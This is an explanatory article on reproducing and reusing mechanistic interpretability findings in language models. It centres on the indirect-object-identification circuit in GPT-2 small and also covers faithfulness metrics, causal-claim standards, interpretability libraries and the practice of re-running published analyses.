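# Reproducing and reusing interpretability methods for language models

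## What it takes to reproduce an interpretability finding

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning model arrives at its output. A language model takes in a text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out which of these matter for some behaviour and what they represent. A typical finding is that a few dozen parts of one model are mostly responsible for picking the right name in one kind of sentence. Other people then use the finding as a test case for new methods or cite it as evidence of how language models work in general. Whether this is justified depends on whether others can reproduce the finding, and on how much of it still holds when the prompts, model or measurement change.

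Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a small network, the MLP, which processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

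### The basic methods and what each can claim

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually infer that the activations encode the property, though the model may never use it. Even that inference can be wrong. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, describe an experiment in which probes for grammatical categories scored quite high on networks with random, untrained weights. The random activations still carried the identity of nearby words, and the probe could learn the grammatical categories from that alone.

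**Feature attribution**, or saliency, scores each piece of the input (usually a word) for its influence on the output. These scores support claims about which inputs mattered for a prediction, but not about how the model used them.

In **activation patching**, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and an altered, counterfactual one, and stores the activations from one run. The researcher then reruns the model on the other prompt, replacing a chosen activation with its stored value. If the output changes, that activation carried information that differs between the prompts and affects the output. This causal claim holds only for the difference between those two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, copies clean activations into the counterfactual run and measures how much of the right answer is recovered. Many other studies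 copy counterfactual activations into the clean run and measure how much of the right answer is lost. Ablation is the broader term for removing a component's contribution by replacing its activation with one from another prompt, an average or zeros.

A **circuit** is a small set of components and connections that is thought to produce a behaviour. The evidence is usually that the behaviour persists when the researcher ablates everything else. Claiming to have found a circuit is a much bigger claim than the previous ones because it concerns the whole model, implying that everything outside the circuit is mostly unnecessary for the behaviour.

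A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually read the texts that activate a feature most, then label it with the concept they claim it represents. The label is a hypothesis that depends on which texts they read.

**Steering** means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations or otherwise altering them. Alishahi and colleagues describe an early case from 2018, in which researchers used a probe's mistakes to adjust a network's internal states and found that its language modelling improved. Steering supports the claim that a given change to the activations produces a given change in the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention.

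### Indirect object identification

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), became the field's standard example after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described how GPT-2 small does it. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

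The obvious counterfactual changes one word, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is now "John". Wang and colleagues mostly used counterfactuals with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave an apple to", where no name is the right answer. These keep the grammar the same but remove the repeated name, which is the cue the model needs.

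They then worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. For each attention head, they replaced its activation with the one from the three-name prompt, but only along the direct route from that head to the place under study, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Three heads in the late layers stood out, the Name Mover Heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Next, they looked for heads that influence where the Name Mover Heads attend, and found four S-Inhibition Heads, which steer them away from "John", the subject. One step further back, Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, the latter with help from Previous Token Heads, signal that "John" has already appeared.

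The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two more that affect the answer. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until the regular Name Movers are removed, and then take over their role, so removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues reported two weaknesses in their circuit, which is the best known in the field. They picked the eight backup heads using a 2% effect threshold, a choice they called arbitrary. The circuit also failed their hardest test, which assumes that removing heads should affect a complete circuit and the full model in the same way. They searched for sets of heads whose removal made the two differ, and the worst sets produced a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

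### From scores to a circuit

Automated methods now do much of what Wang and colleagues did by hand. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition between such methods. It divides the typical procedure into two stages, scoring all the components and then selecting some. Scoring by patching every connection in turn is accurate but slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects quickly from gradients, and a refined version, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps. The simplest way to select components is to keep those with the highest scores, up to some size limit.

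The highest-scoring connections can be chosen by signed score or by absolute size. Suppose four connections score +0.9, −0.6, +0.3 and +0.05, and there is room for two. Ranking by signed score keeps +0.9 and +0.3, while ranking by absolute size keeps +0.9 and −0.6. The first method gives a circuit of parts that help the model answer correctly, and the second gives a circuit of parts with a large effect, including harmful ones such as the Negative Name Movers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found both aims in the literature under the same name, and scored each separately in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods. Because the same scores can produce two different circuits, reproducing a study requires matching the ranking rule as well as the scores.

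### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the usual measure of how well a circuit accounts for the full model. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of task performance, typically the logit difference. m(model) is its value for the full model, m(circuit) its value after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(empty) its value after ablating everything. If the circuit scores 3, the empty circuit 0 and the full model 4, faithfulness is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model. Faithfulness can also fall below 0, and it can exceed 1 because the ablated parts may have been suppressing the right answer.

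Faithfulness depends on the empty circuit's score, and would be 2/3 in the example if that score were 1. Wang and colleagues left this score out. They reported a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56 between the model and the circuit, and concluded that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. That figure agrees with the formula only if the empty circuit scores zero.

Even the order of averaging can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 2 and 2, and the empty circuit scores zero on both. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried both on the real IOI circuit and got a substantially higher score when they divided prompt by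 prompt. Someone who re-implemented the study from a loose description could easily miss the published number for this reason alone.

### Four things people do with a finding

*Reproduction* means running the original code on the original model and data to check whether it gives the reported result. For IOI, this means running the released code on GPT-2 small and checking for the 87%. Success shows that the number comes from that procedure, but any bug in the code will be reproduced too.

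*Replication* means testing the same claim with an independent implementation. A researcher might write path patching from scratch and check whether it identifies the same heads. Agreement is better evidence than a successful re-run, since two implementations are unlikely to share a mistake. Disagreement is harder to interpret because either implementation may be wrong, or the paper may have left out an important detail.

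A *generalisation test* checks whether the finding holds for prompts, tasks or models that were not used to produce it. A finding can fail this test even if the original study contains no errors. For example, a claim about GPT-2 small can still be true of that model if it doesn't hold in a larger one, though it may be much less interesting.

*Reuse* applies a released method, tool or trained part to a new question. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, used the original IOI dataset code to generate 1,000 prompt pairs and study how heads interact. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used the published circuit as a reference to examine the faithfulness score. Neither group set out to confirm the circuit, but this kind of reuse tends to reveal its weak points.

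In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Steering changed the rhyme word only when applied at the line break before the line. The model and the tools for reading its features were proprietary. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the experiment on four much smaller open models and had to find the features another way. Steering again worked at only one position, but this was the end of the prompt, right by the rhyme word, instead of the line break. Jacopin concludes that he reproduced the original figure's "shape, not its mechanism", and calls the work a stress test, not a faithful reproduction. That description seems right, because the model, features and prompts all differed from the original. We can't tell which difference caused the mismatch, and the original claim about Claude still stands.

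Fields define "reproduced" and "replicated" differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two terms in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). "Reproduced" now means that another team got the result with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means that the team used its own. The US National Academies, as quoted in the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), also expect a replication to use new data. According to that survey, most published computing work still follows ACM's old definitions. A paper described as a "replication" may therefore report only a re-run with the original materials, so readers need to check what its authors kept the same.

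### What a finding depends on

"GPT-2 small does IOI with these 26 heads" is shorthand for a longer statement with at least six ingredients.

| Ingredient | In the original IOI study | What a researcher asks by changing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Do other models solve the task the same way? |
| Prompts | 15 templates, two names, one of them repeated | Does the account cover other wordings and cases? |
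| Counterfactual | Three unrelated names | Which parts matter for a different contrast? |
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names | Which parts matter for another aspect of the output? |
| Method | Path patching, backwards from the output | Does another search lead to the same parts? |
| Settings | Average activations as replacements, chosen token positions, a 2% threshold | Does the result hang on choices outside the claim? |

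The choice of metric can change how well a model appears to perform a task, and therefore how many failures a researcher has to explain. Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for GPT-2 small on IOI, counting how often the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its most likely next word and got 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The prompts also differ between these studies, so the scoring rule does not account for all of the variation.

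The circuit that patching finds depends on the choice of counterfactual prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the three-name prompts with prompts that swap the two names. One of the four Induction Heads ranks second among all 144 heads with the three-name prompts, but all four drop out of the top 26 with the swapped prompts. This happens because the swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the replacement activations still carry the signal that something is repeated, and patching cannot reveal the heads that detect it. Both rankings are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the prompt.

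The patching method can also change how important a head appears. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched in both directions on the same three-name prompts. One Name Mover ranked first among all heads when they restored its clean activation in a counterfactual run, but only twelfth when they removed that activation from a clean run. In the clean run, other heads can compensate for its loss.

Settings are what papers most easily leave vague. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. When they re-scored the IOI circuit with other reasonable choices, such as cutting connections instead of whole heads, some scores rose well above 100%. They argue that such choices partly define the task. For example, replacing activations with zeros destroys whatever leads the model to produce a name at all, so a circuit has to include those components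 to score well. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to pick between names.

The choice of replacement activations can reverse a comparison between circuits. Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of the same size, and checked whether the faithfulness score favoured the circuit that agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. The score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, 3.9% when they were zeros and 33.9% when they were averages. They also used activations from other prompts to measure agreement, so the test is not neutral between the three methods. Still, being wrong in about a third of comparisons with averages is a lot for a score that people use to choose between circuits.

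Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium. A small number of heads directly affected the output there too, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

Reproducing a finding also depends on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from under 1%. They say their analysis does not cover what happens inside the model on these prompts. Even replacing examples with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026).

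*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning that a neuron can appear to represent different things depending on the dataset used to study it. Bolukbasi and colleagues read the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels fitted neither description. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Each set of sentences looked convincing by itself, but random directions in the activation space, which nobody would expect to mean anything, produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Part of the explanation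 is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together, so the extreme sentences in almost any direction will resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended running such experiments on several datasets. Five years later BlackboxNLP, the main workshop on interpreting language models, cited illusions of this kind when it opened a special track for reproducing published results.

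## Stating a claim and releasing what others need to test it

A claim can fail a test only if it is stated precisely. For example, it is hard to think of a result that would refute "GPT-2 small has a circuit for indirect object identification". If other heads turned out to matter, a defender could say that the circuit is a bit larger than people thought, and if the circuit failed on new sentences, that those sentences were a different task.

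### Writing a claim that can fail

A testable version has to name the model and the inputs, say whether the claim is causal, list what it assumes, and commit to a prediction about cases outside the original experiment. For the IOI circuit, it could read:

> In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads at listed token positions are enough to favour the right name on sentences from the 15 published templates. This claim is causal. If we replace all other head outputs with their averages over three-name prompts from the same template, the logit difference should stay at or above 80% of the full model's. We assume that these averages remove the information about which name is repeated and nothing else the task needs, that the MLPs run as normal, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. We think the heads work by detecting the repeated name, so a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors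 and a third mention of "John" should not.

Any part of this could turn out to be wrong. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but someone who re-runs the experiment can tell whether their result falls above or below it. Wang and colleagues tested the final prediction. The extra "Mary" caused the errors described earlier, but after an extra "John" the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, so the added length alone did not cause the errors.

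The assumption about MLPs matters. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the claim "These 26 heads do IOI" is false if taken literally.

The rewritten claim is also that these heads are enough, which leaves open whether another set would be too. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. The larger circuit is still preferable because it behaves more like the full model when both lose the same randomly chosen heads or a whole class of heads.

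The same study has a good example of a narrow claim that could easily have failed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on where "John" first appeared, not which name it was. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where the position differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When the sentences had a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much.

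### An audit of causal claims

In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that every causal paper should state its identification assumptions, a term from econometrics for the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, patching does not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the metric reflects the behaviour of interest. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that the second assumption can fail, because patching a direction in activation space can change the output as expected even when the model's normal behaviour does not depend on that direction.

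Lin and Liu picked ten papers by hand to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which tests whether a model's internals match a simpler causal model. One person coded each paper on four points:

- whether the abstract makes a causal claim and says what supports it
- whether the main text states the identification assumptions
- whether the study includes a test that could have refuted the claim
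- whether a score such as faithfulness stands in for the missing assumptions

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu judged that none had a test that could have refuted its claim, though three had a partial one. Five papers used a score in place of the assumptions, and three more partly did.

Two coders then reviewed 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and basic details like the venue. They again found no dedicated section, but this adds little to the first result because an abstract can't show whether the paper has one. Other counts depended on the coding rules. The number of papers in which a score was used in place of assumptions was 19 if the coders' disagreements were settled with the milder label and 26 if they were settled with the harsher one. The coders' agreement on how well papers disclosed their assumptions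 was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Lin and Liu are also hard on the IOI paper in their audit. They describe its circuit as ten heads, when it has 26, and code the study as having no test that could have refuted its claim. But the circuit failed a completeness test, which looks a lot like a test of whether it covers all the causal routes. The study does not, however, list its assumptions in one place.

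Lin and Liu recommend that authors state in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, give a numbered list of its assumptions in the main text, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. They reply to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that authors who think so can drop the causal vocabulary. They concede that sections written to follow these recommendations could become boilerplate.

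### Matching the claim to the evidence

In another position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims by the kind of evidence each needs. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

Claims about a model can be associational, interventional or counterfactual, in that order of strength, and evidence for a weaker kind doesn't justify a stronger one. Associational evidence shows that two things go together. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. Interventional evidence shows that changing one thing changes another on average. If altering those activations makes the model refuse more often, then the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions.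 A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as the claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt it had complied with.

An experiment in *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between finding information in a model's activations and showing that it affects the output. They used sentences like "Sarah walked because she" and looked for gender in the activations of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. A probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position. They also learned a direction in the activations and swapped the values along it between prompts to make the model switch pronouns. This worked at far fewer layers and positions, so most of what the probe could read apparently had little to do with the choice of pronoun.

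According to Joshi and colleagues, being on the right rung isn't sufficient, because several explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. For example, an autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q reconstructs activations x with error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². For any invertible map a, replacing the encoder with a⁻¹∘r and the decoder with q∘a changes the features but not the error, because the new decoder undoes the remixing. Requiring sparsity rules out only some of the alternatives, so a low error does not show that the features are the ones the model uses. Similarly, a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be the only one.

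They recommend a seven-item checklist. Authors write down the exact quantity they measured, the rung of their method, the rung of their claim, and whether the method is strong enough to support the claim. If it isn't, they run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They also list the alternative explanations they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

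Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often papers overreach. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers under human oversight, and 53.5% of the claims were worded above the rung of their evidence. Excluding cases that rest only on a word like "the" in "the circuit" or on a conventional verb lowers this to 47%. I would put the lower end of the range below 47%, because the same model flagged only 41.9% when it repeated the annotation with a fixed prompt. Seven language models all assigned the same rung to a claim in just 34% of cases. The paper also classifies its central example, "encodes", inconsistently. The annotation guide puts it on the counterfactual rung, while the checklist at the end of the paper puts it on the associational one. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

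One pragmatic objection is that if a method succeeds on a well-chosen test task, it doesn't matter whether it has found the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the test task carries over only if the method has picked up something that also matters elsewhere, and they point to probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed.

The other objection is that the upper two rungs may not differ much in a neural network. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt twice, with and without a change. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also requires deciding what to hold fixed. They leave open the question of when patching already gives the counterfactual answer.

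### What to release

A precise claim has limited use if nobody else can run the experiment, and people who try often find that the code is broken or missing. A full release would contain the following.

- The exact versions of all software, along with the numerical precision. TransformerLens, a widely used library, now keeps a model's original weights by default, whereas its older loading path rescaled and centred some of them. The same analysis can therefore see different activations after an upgrade, unless the user switches on a compatibility mode.
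- The exact revision of the model and its tokenizer. A name like "gpt2" on a hosting site can point to different files at different times, and a revision number rules this out.
- Every prompt with its counterfactual, as a file and not as a description. Without both sets of prompts, nobody can work out how much of the gap in IOI accuracy between *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* and the original study comes from the sentences and how much from the scoring.
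- The random seeds for generating prompts, splitting data and training. With these, a failure to match the published number points to a real difference in the code or set-up, and not to an unlucky draw.
- The scores of all components, as well as the final circuit. If another group recovers 24 of 26 heads, the scores show whether the other two barely made the cut or whether the methods really disagree. They also let others apply a different threshold without repeating the search.
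- Any trained probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. Retraining need not give the same features, so "feature 1466" means nothing without the autoencoder it belongs to.
- A script for every table and figure, starting from the raw results. This settles questions that a methods section tends to skip, such as whether the authors averaged before or after dividing.

Numerical precision is worth reporting, especially for newer models. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding error can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports a half-precision test on one such model, Mixtral, in which the logit errors relative to the standard implementation had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible next to a logit difference of 3.56, but it could reorder components with nearly equal scores.

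### Software libraries

Most researchers use an existing library for patching, and their choice of library affects which models they can later test the finding on.

TransformerLens originally rewrote every supported model in a single common implementation. Code for one model then worked on the others, but each new architecture needed its own reimplementation, according to the migration guide. Version 3.0 instead applies common names to the original model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. This requires one adapter per architecture, and 48 were available at launch. According to the library's *Model Tables* page, the developers plan to remove the old system in the next major version, so older analyses will depend on old versions of the library.

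*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents nnsight, a library that works on PyTorch models as they are and lets researchers write almost any operation on the activations or gradients. Because nnsight uses each model's own names for its parts, an analysis of Llama needs editing before it runs on GPT-2. An add-on, *nnterp* (2025), supplies common names while keeping the original Hugging Face implementations.

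| Library | What it is best at | What ties an analysis to one architecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TransformerLens | Patching, attribution and attention analysis with ready-made tools | Someone has to write an adapter for each architecture |
| nnsight with NDIF | Custom experiments, including on very large open models | Each model's own component names, unless nnterp covers it |
| pyvene | Interventions that researchers can save, share and train | Built-in support covers a limited set of model types, and users must extend it to others |
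| SAELens | Loading and using sparse autoencoders | Each autoencoder fits one place in one model |

nnsight represents an experiment as a graph of operations separate from the model. Researchers can save the graph as a JSON text file, put it under version control, and send it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. The service is useful because a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory to run, but an experiment that relies on it can be repeated only while the service hosts the model or someone else can. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Better models were already available, so they suspect that engineering difficulties were partly responsible.

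Pyvene goes further in separating the experiment from the code. The user describes an intervention in a short configuration (which layer, which component, what kind of change) and can upload it together with the altered model. Pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which reuse the same component at every time step, and can intervene at a single step where ordinary tools would intervene at all of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility makes it slower and that they had not yet scaled it across many GPUs. They repeated a well-known experiment on where GPT2-XL stores facts in about 20 lines of code. They say the result fully reproduces the original, but their evidence is a figure that looks the same, with no numerical comparison.

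### Murano

Researchers often need several of these libraries in one study and have to write code to pass results between them. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that does this for them. A Murano analysis is a list of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations, finding important heads, patching them and measuring the effect. Each step declares the named results it needs and produces, and all steps share one container of results. Before a step runs, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type.

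Components also get a standard address. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` is the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token (the query determines what a head attends to). A later step can use the heads that an earlier one selected without anyone translating their names. Murano runs on top of nnterp and nnsight, so it shares their limits on supported models. When saving, it skips result types it doesn't support, usually with a warning, so users should check that the saved files are complete.

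Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on two published studies. They call these tests reproductions, but they wrote new code, so the tests are replications in the terms used here. For IOI, they replaced each head's output at the final token with its output on a corrupted prompt. The three heads whose replacement hurt performance most were the original Name Movers, and the two whose replacement helped most were the Negative Name Movers.

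The rest of the circuit matched less well. S-Inhibition Heads should steer all three Name Movers towards the right name. Patching their influence on two of the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, but patching their influence on the third raised it by 4.9%. Removing all three Name Movers raised the logit difference by 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520, whereas Wang and colleagues saw a 5% drop. I don't think this last mismatch is worrying, because the logit difference barely changes in either case, as you would expect if the Backup Name Movers take over.

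The other study was by Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found a direction in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B that separates true statements from false ones. Murano computes it by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding the direction to false statements moved the model 0.88 of the way towards treating them as true, compared with 0.85 in the original. Subtracting it from true statements moved the model 0.98 of the way towards treating them as false, compared with 0.97. Probe accuracies matched less closely, and the largest of the 24 differences was 10.53 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not vary the samples or settings, so we cannot tell whether a difference of that size is unusual.

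Murano's developers also compared code length. The IOI head search took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight, and one truth-direction experiment took 10 and 14. Shorter code leaves fewer places for mistakes, but the developers point out that these counts don't measure usability or reproducibility. A comparison of documented features doesn't measure them either. Murano is the only library that covers all seven categories in that comparison, but its developers chose the categories.

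### What authors say they disclose

Conferences have tried to get authors to release such details by requiring them to fill in a checklist. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers across the whole field, including interpretability.

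Authors answered yes to questions about experiments and data much more often than to questions about risks or human participants. They were supposed to explain each no, but in the main track 44.9% of these explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. A short explanation can be good, but contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 15.5% of main-track papers (6% of all checklists, according to the abstract), authors answered no to a general question and yes to one that depends on it. For example, some said that they used no datasets, code or models and then that they had documented them. A form that greys out the dependent questions after a no would prevent this.

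Each yes on the checklist comes with a reference to a section of the paper. Some authors cited the same few sections repeatedly, in one case making over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Jinnath and Zhao noticed papers that cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. But they did not check systematically whether the cited sections contain what the authors ticked, so the study doesn't show how often stated and actual disclosure differ. They cite earlier work which found that papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. That gives authors a reason to tick yes, and they would have the same reason with a checklist of causal assumptions. A reviewer would learn more from opening the repository and running one script than from reading either checklist.

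### Findings on closed models

Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments behind some findings. Commercial services return a model's text but generally not its activations or gradients, and NDIF can host only models whose weights are public. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme-planning experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, even with a detailed description of the method.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a way to handle research that authors can't fully release. They have in mind claims that a powerful model is safe enough, and not interpretability as such, but much of the scheme would carry over. It has three tiers:

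- Public disclosure is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and the claim gets full weight.
- Controlled disclosure is for material that would be risky to publish. Independent reviewers see it in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate. The claim then counts as strong but qualified.
- Restricted disclosure is for material that even those reviewers can't see. Authors may still mention the result as context, but can't rest a conclusion about safety on it.

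Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which surrounding systems, and how uncertain their results are. A confidential panel of five to seven members would review findings with dangerous content, and a pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle. Proprietary material without such content could go to a single reviewer, who could run the authors' code on the company's machines and try a few new prompts. Most interpretability work on closed models would probably qualify for this single review, since the obstacle is usually commercial secrecy rather than danger.

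Critics could say that the few people qualified to review such work often have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone affiliated with the companies, recuse reviewers who had collaborated with the authors in the past five years, and log all access to the material. This would help, but it would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers. Another worry is that results from a fixed test are weak evidence about a model in use, where prompts and surrounding systems keep changing. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but answer that stating the test conditions at least lets readers trace the uncertainty.

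Companies can publish elsewhere to avoid a conference's rules, and I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of safety claims, but two of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit appeared on Anthropic's own Transformer Circuits Thread, where a conference's rules don't apply. Even without new rules, companies could run the same code on an open model as well and release everything for that half of the study. Outsiders could then check the method, though not the results from the closed model.

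## Re-running a published analysis

Running someone else's code rarely gives exactly the published number. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) cites a survey of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from language-processing research, in which the two scores were identical in 14% of pairs. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which draws on the same survey, reports that 59.2% of the repeated scores were worse than the originals, as you would expect if authors tend to publish their better runs. Anyone who re-runs an interpretability analysis should therefore expect some gap, and needs a way to tell a harmless gap from a serious one.

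### The order of work

The first step is to write down the claim and the tolerance before running anything. If someone waits until they see a re-run score of 0.72 to decide whether it is close enough to a published 0.66, their answer will depend on what they hoped for. It helps to set separate standards for the value, the finding and the conclusion, a distinction that *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* takes from earlier work. For the IOI circuit, the value is 87%, the finding is that 26 heads preserve most of the model's performance, and the conclusion is that these heads work by detecting the repeated name. A re-run that gives 80% would not reproduce the value but would still support the finding.

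A fixed percentage is the simplest tolerance, but it ignores how noisy the analysis is. A 5% gap from the paper's result could be noise if five runs of the same code differ from each other by 10%, but even a 1% gap should be investigated if the runs agree to the last digit. One alternative is to choose a rule in advance, such as "within the range of five re-runs", and calculate the number later.

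Next, the researcher rebuilds the software environment, because differences in it can change the results. In an example from Belz, a program that grades essays by language learners had a published score of 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another researcher ran the same code with the same random seed on a Mac and got 0.680. Running it in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it depends on, gave 0.722. Two other teams ran the original code in their own environments and also got 0.680. Judging the original paper by the majority of re-runs would have counted against it, even though the environment seems to explain most of the gap.

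Belz argues that a repeat should show how much a result varies in ordinary use. Re-running an analysis in a container doesn't show this, because researchers don't normally work in containers. It therefore makes sense to recover the published number in a container first, and then rerun the analysis with current software to see whether the number depends on the old versions.

The third step is to run the original code several times, either unedited or with a log of every edit it needs to run. Belz recommends two phases. In the first, the researcher keeps everything the same and measures how much the results vary. If they vary more than expected, some condition must have changed unnoticed, so the researcher looks for it, fixes it and repeats the runs. In the second phase, the researcher deliberately changes conditions such as the seed or the test data. Any variation beyond that seen in the first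 phase is an estimate of the effect of those changes. Both phases should use the same number of runs, since small samples give poor estimates of variation.

Settings that look trivial can change results. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists thresholds for rare words, the treatment of ties and the handling of capital letters among those that have had surprisingly large effects. Ties could also affect which connections are included in a circuit. If two connections have the same score and there is room for only one, the choice depends on the sorting function.

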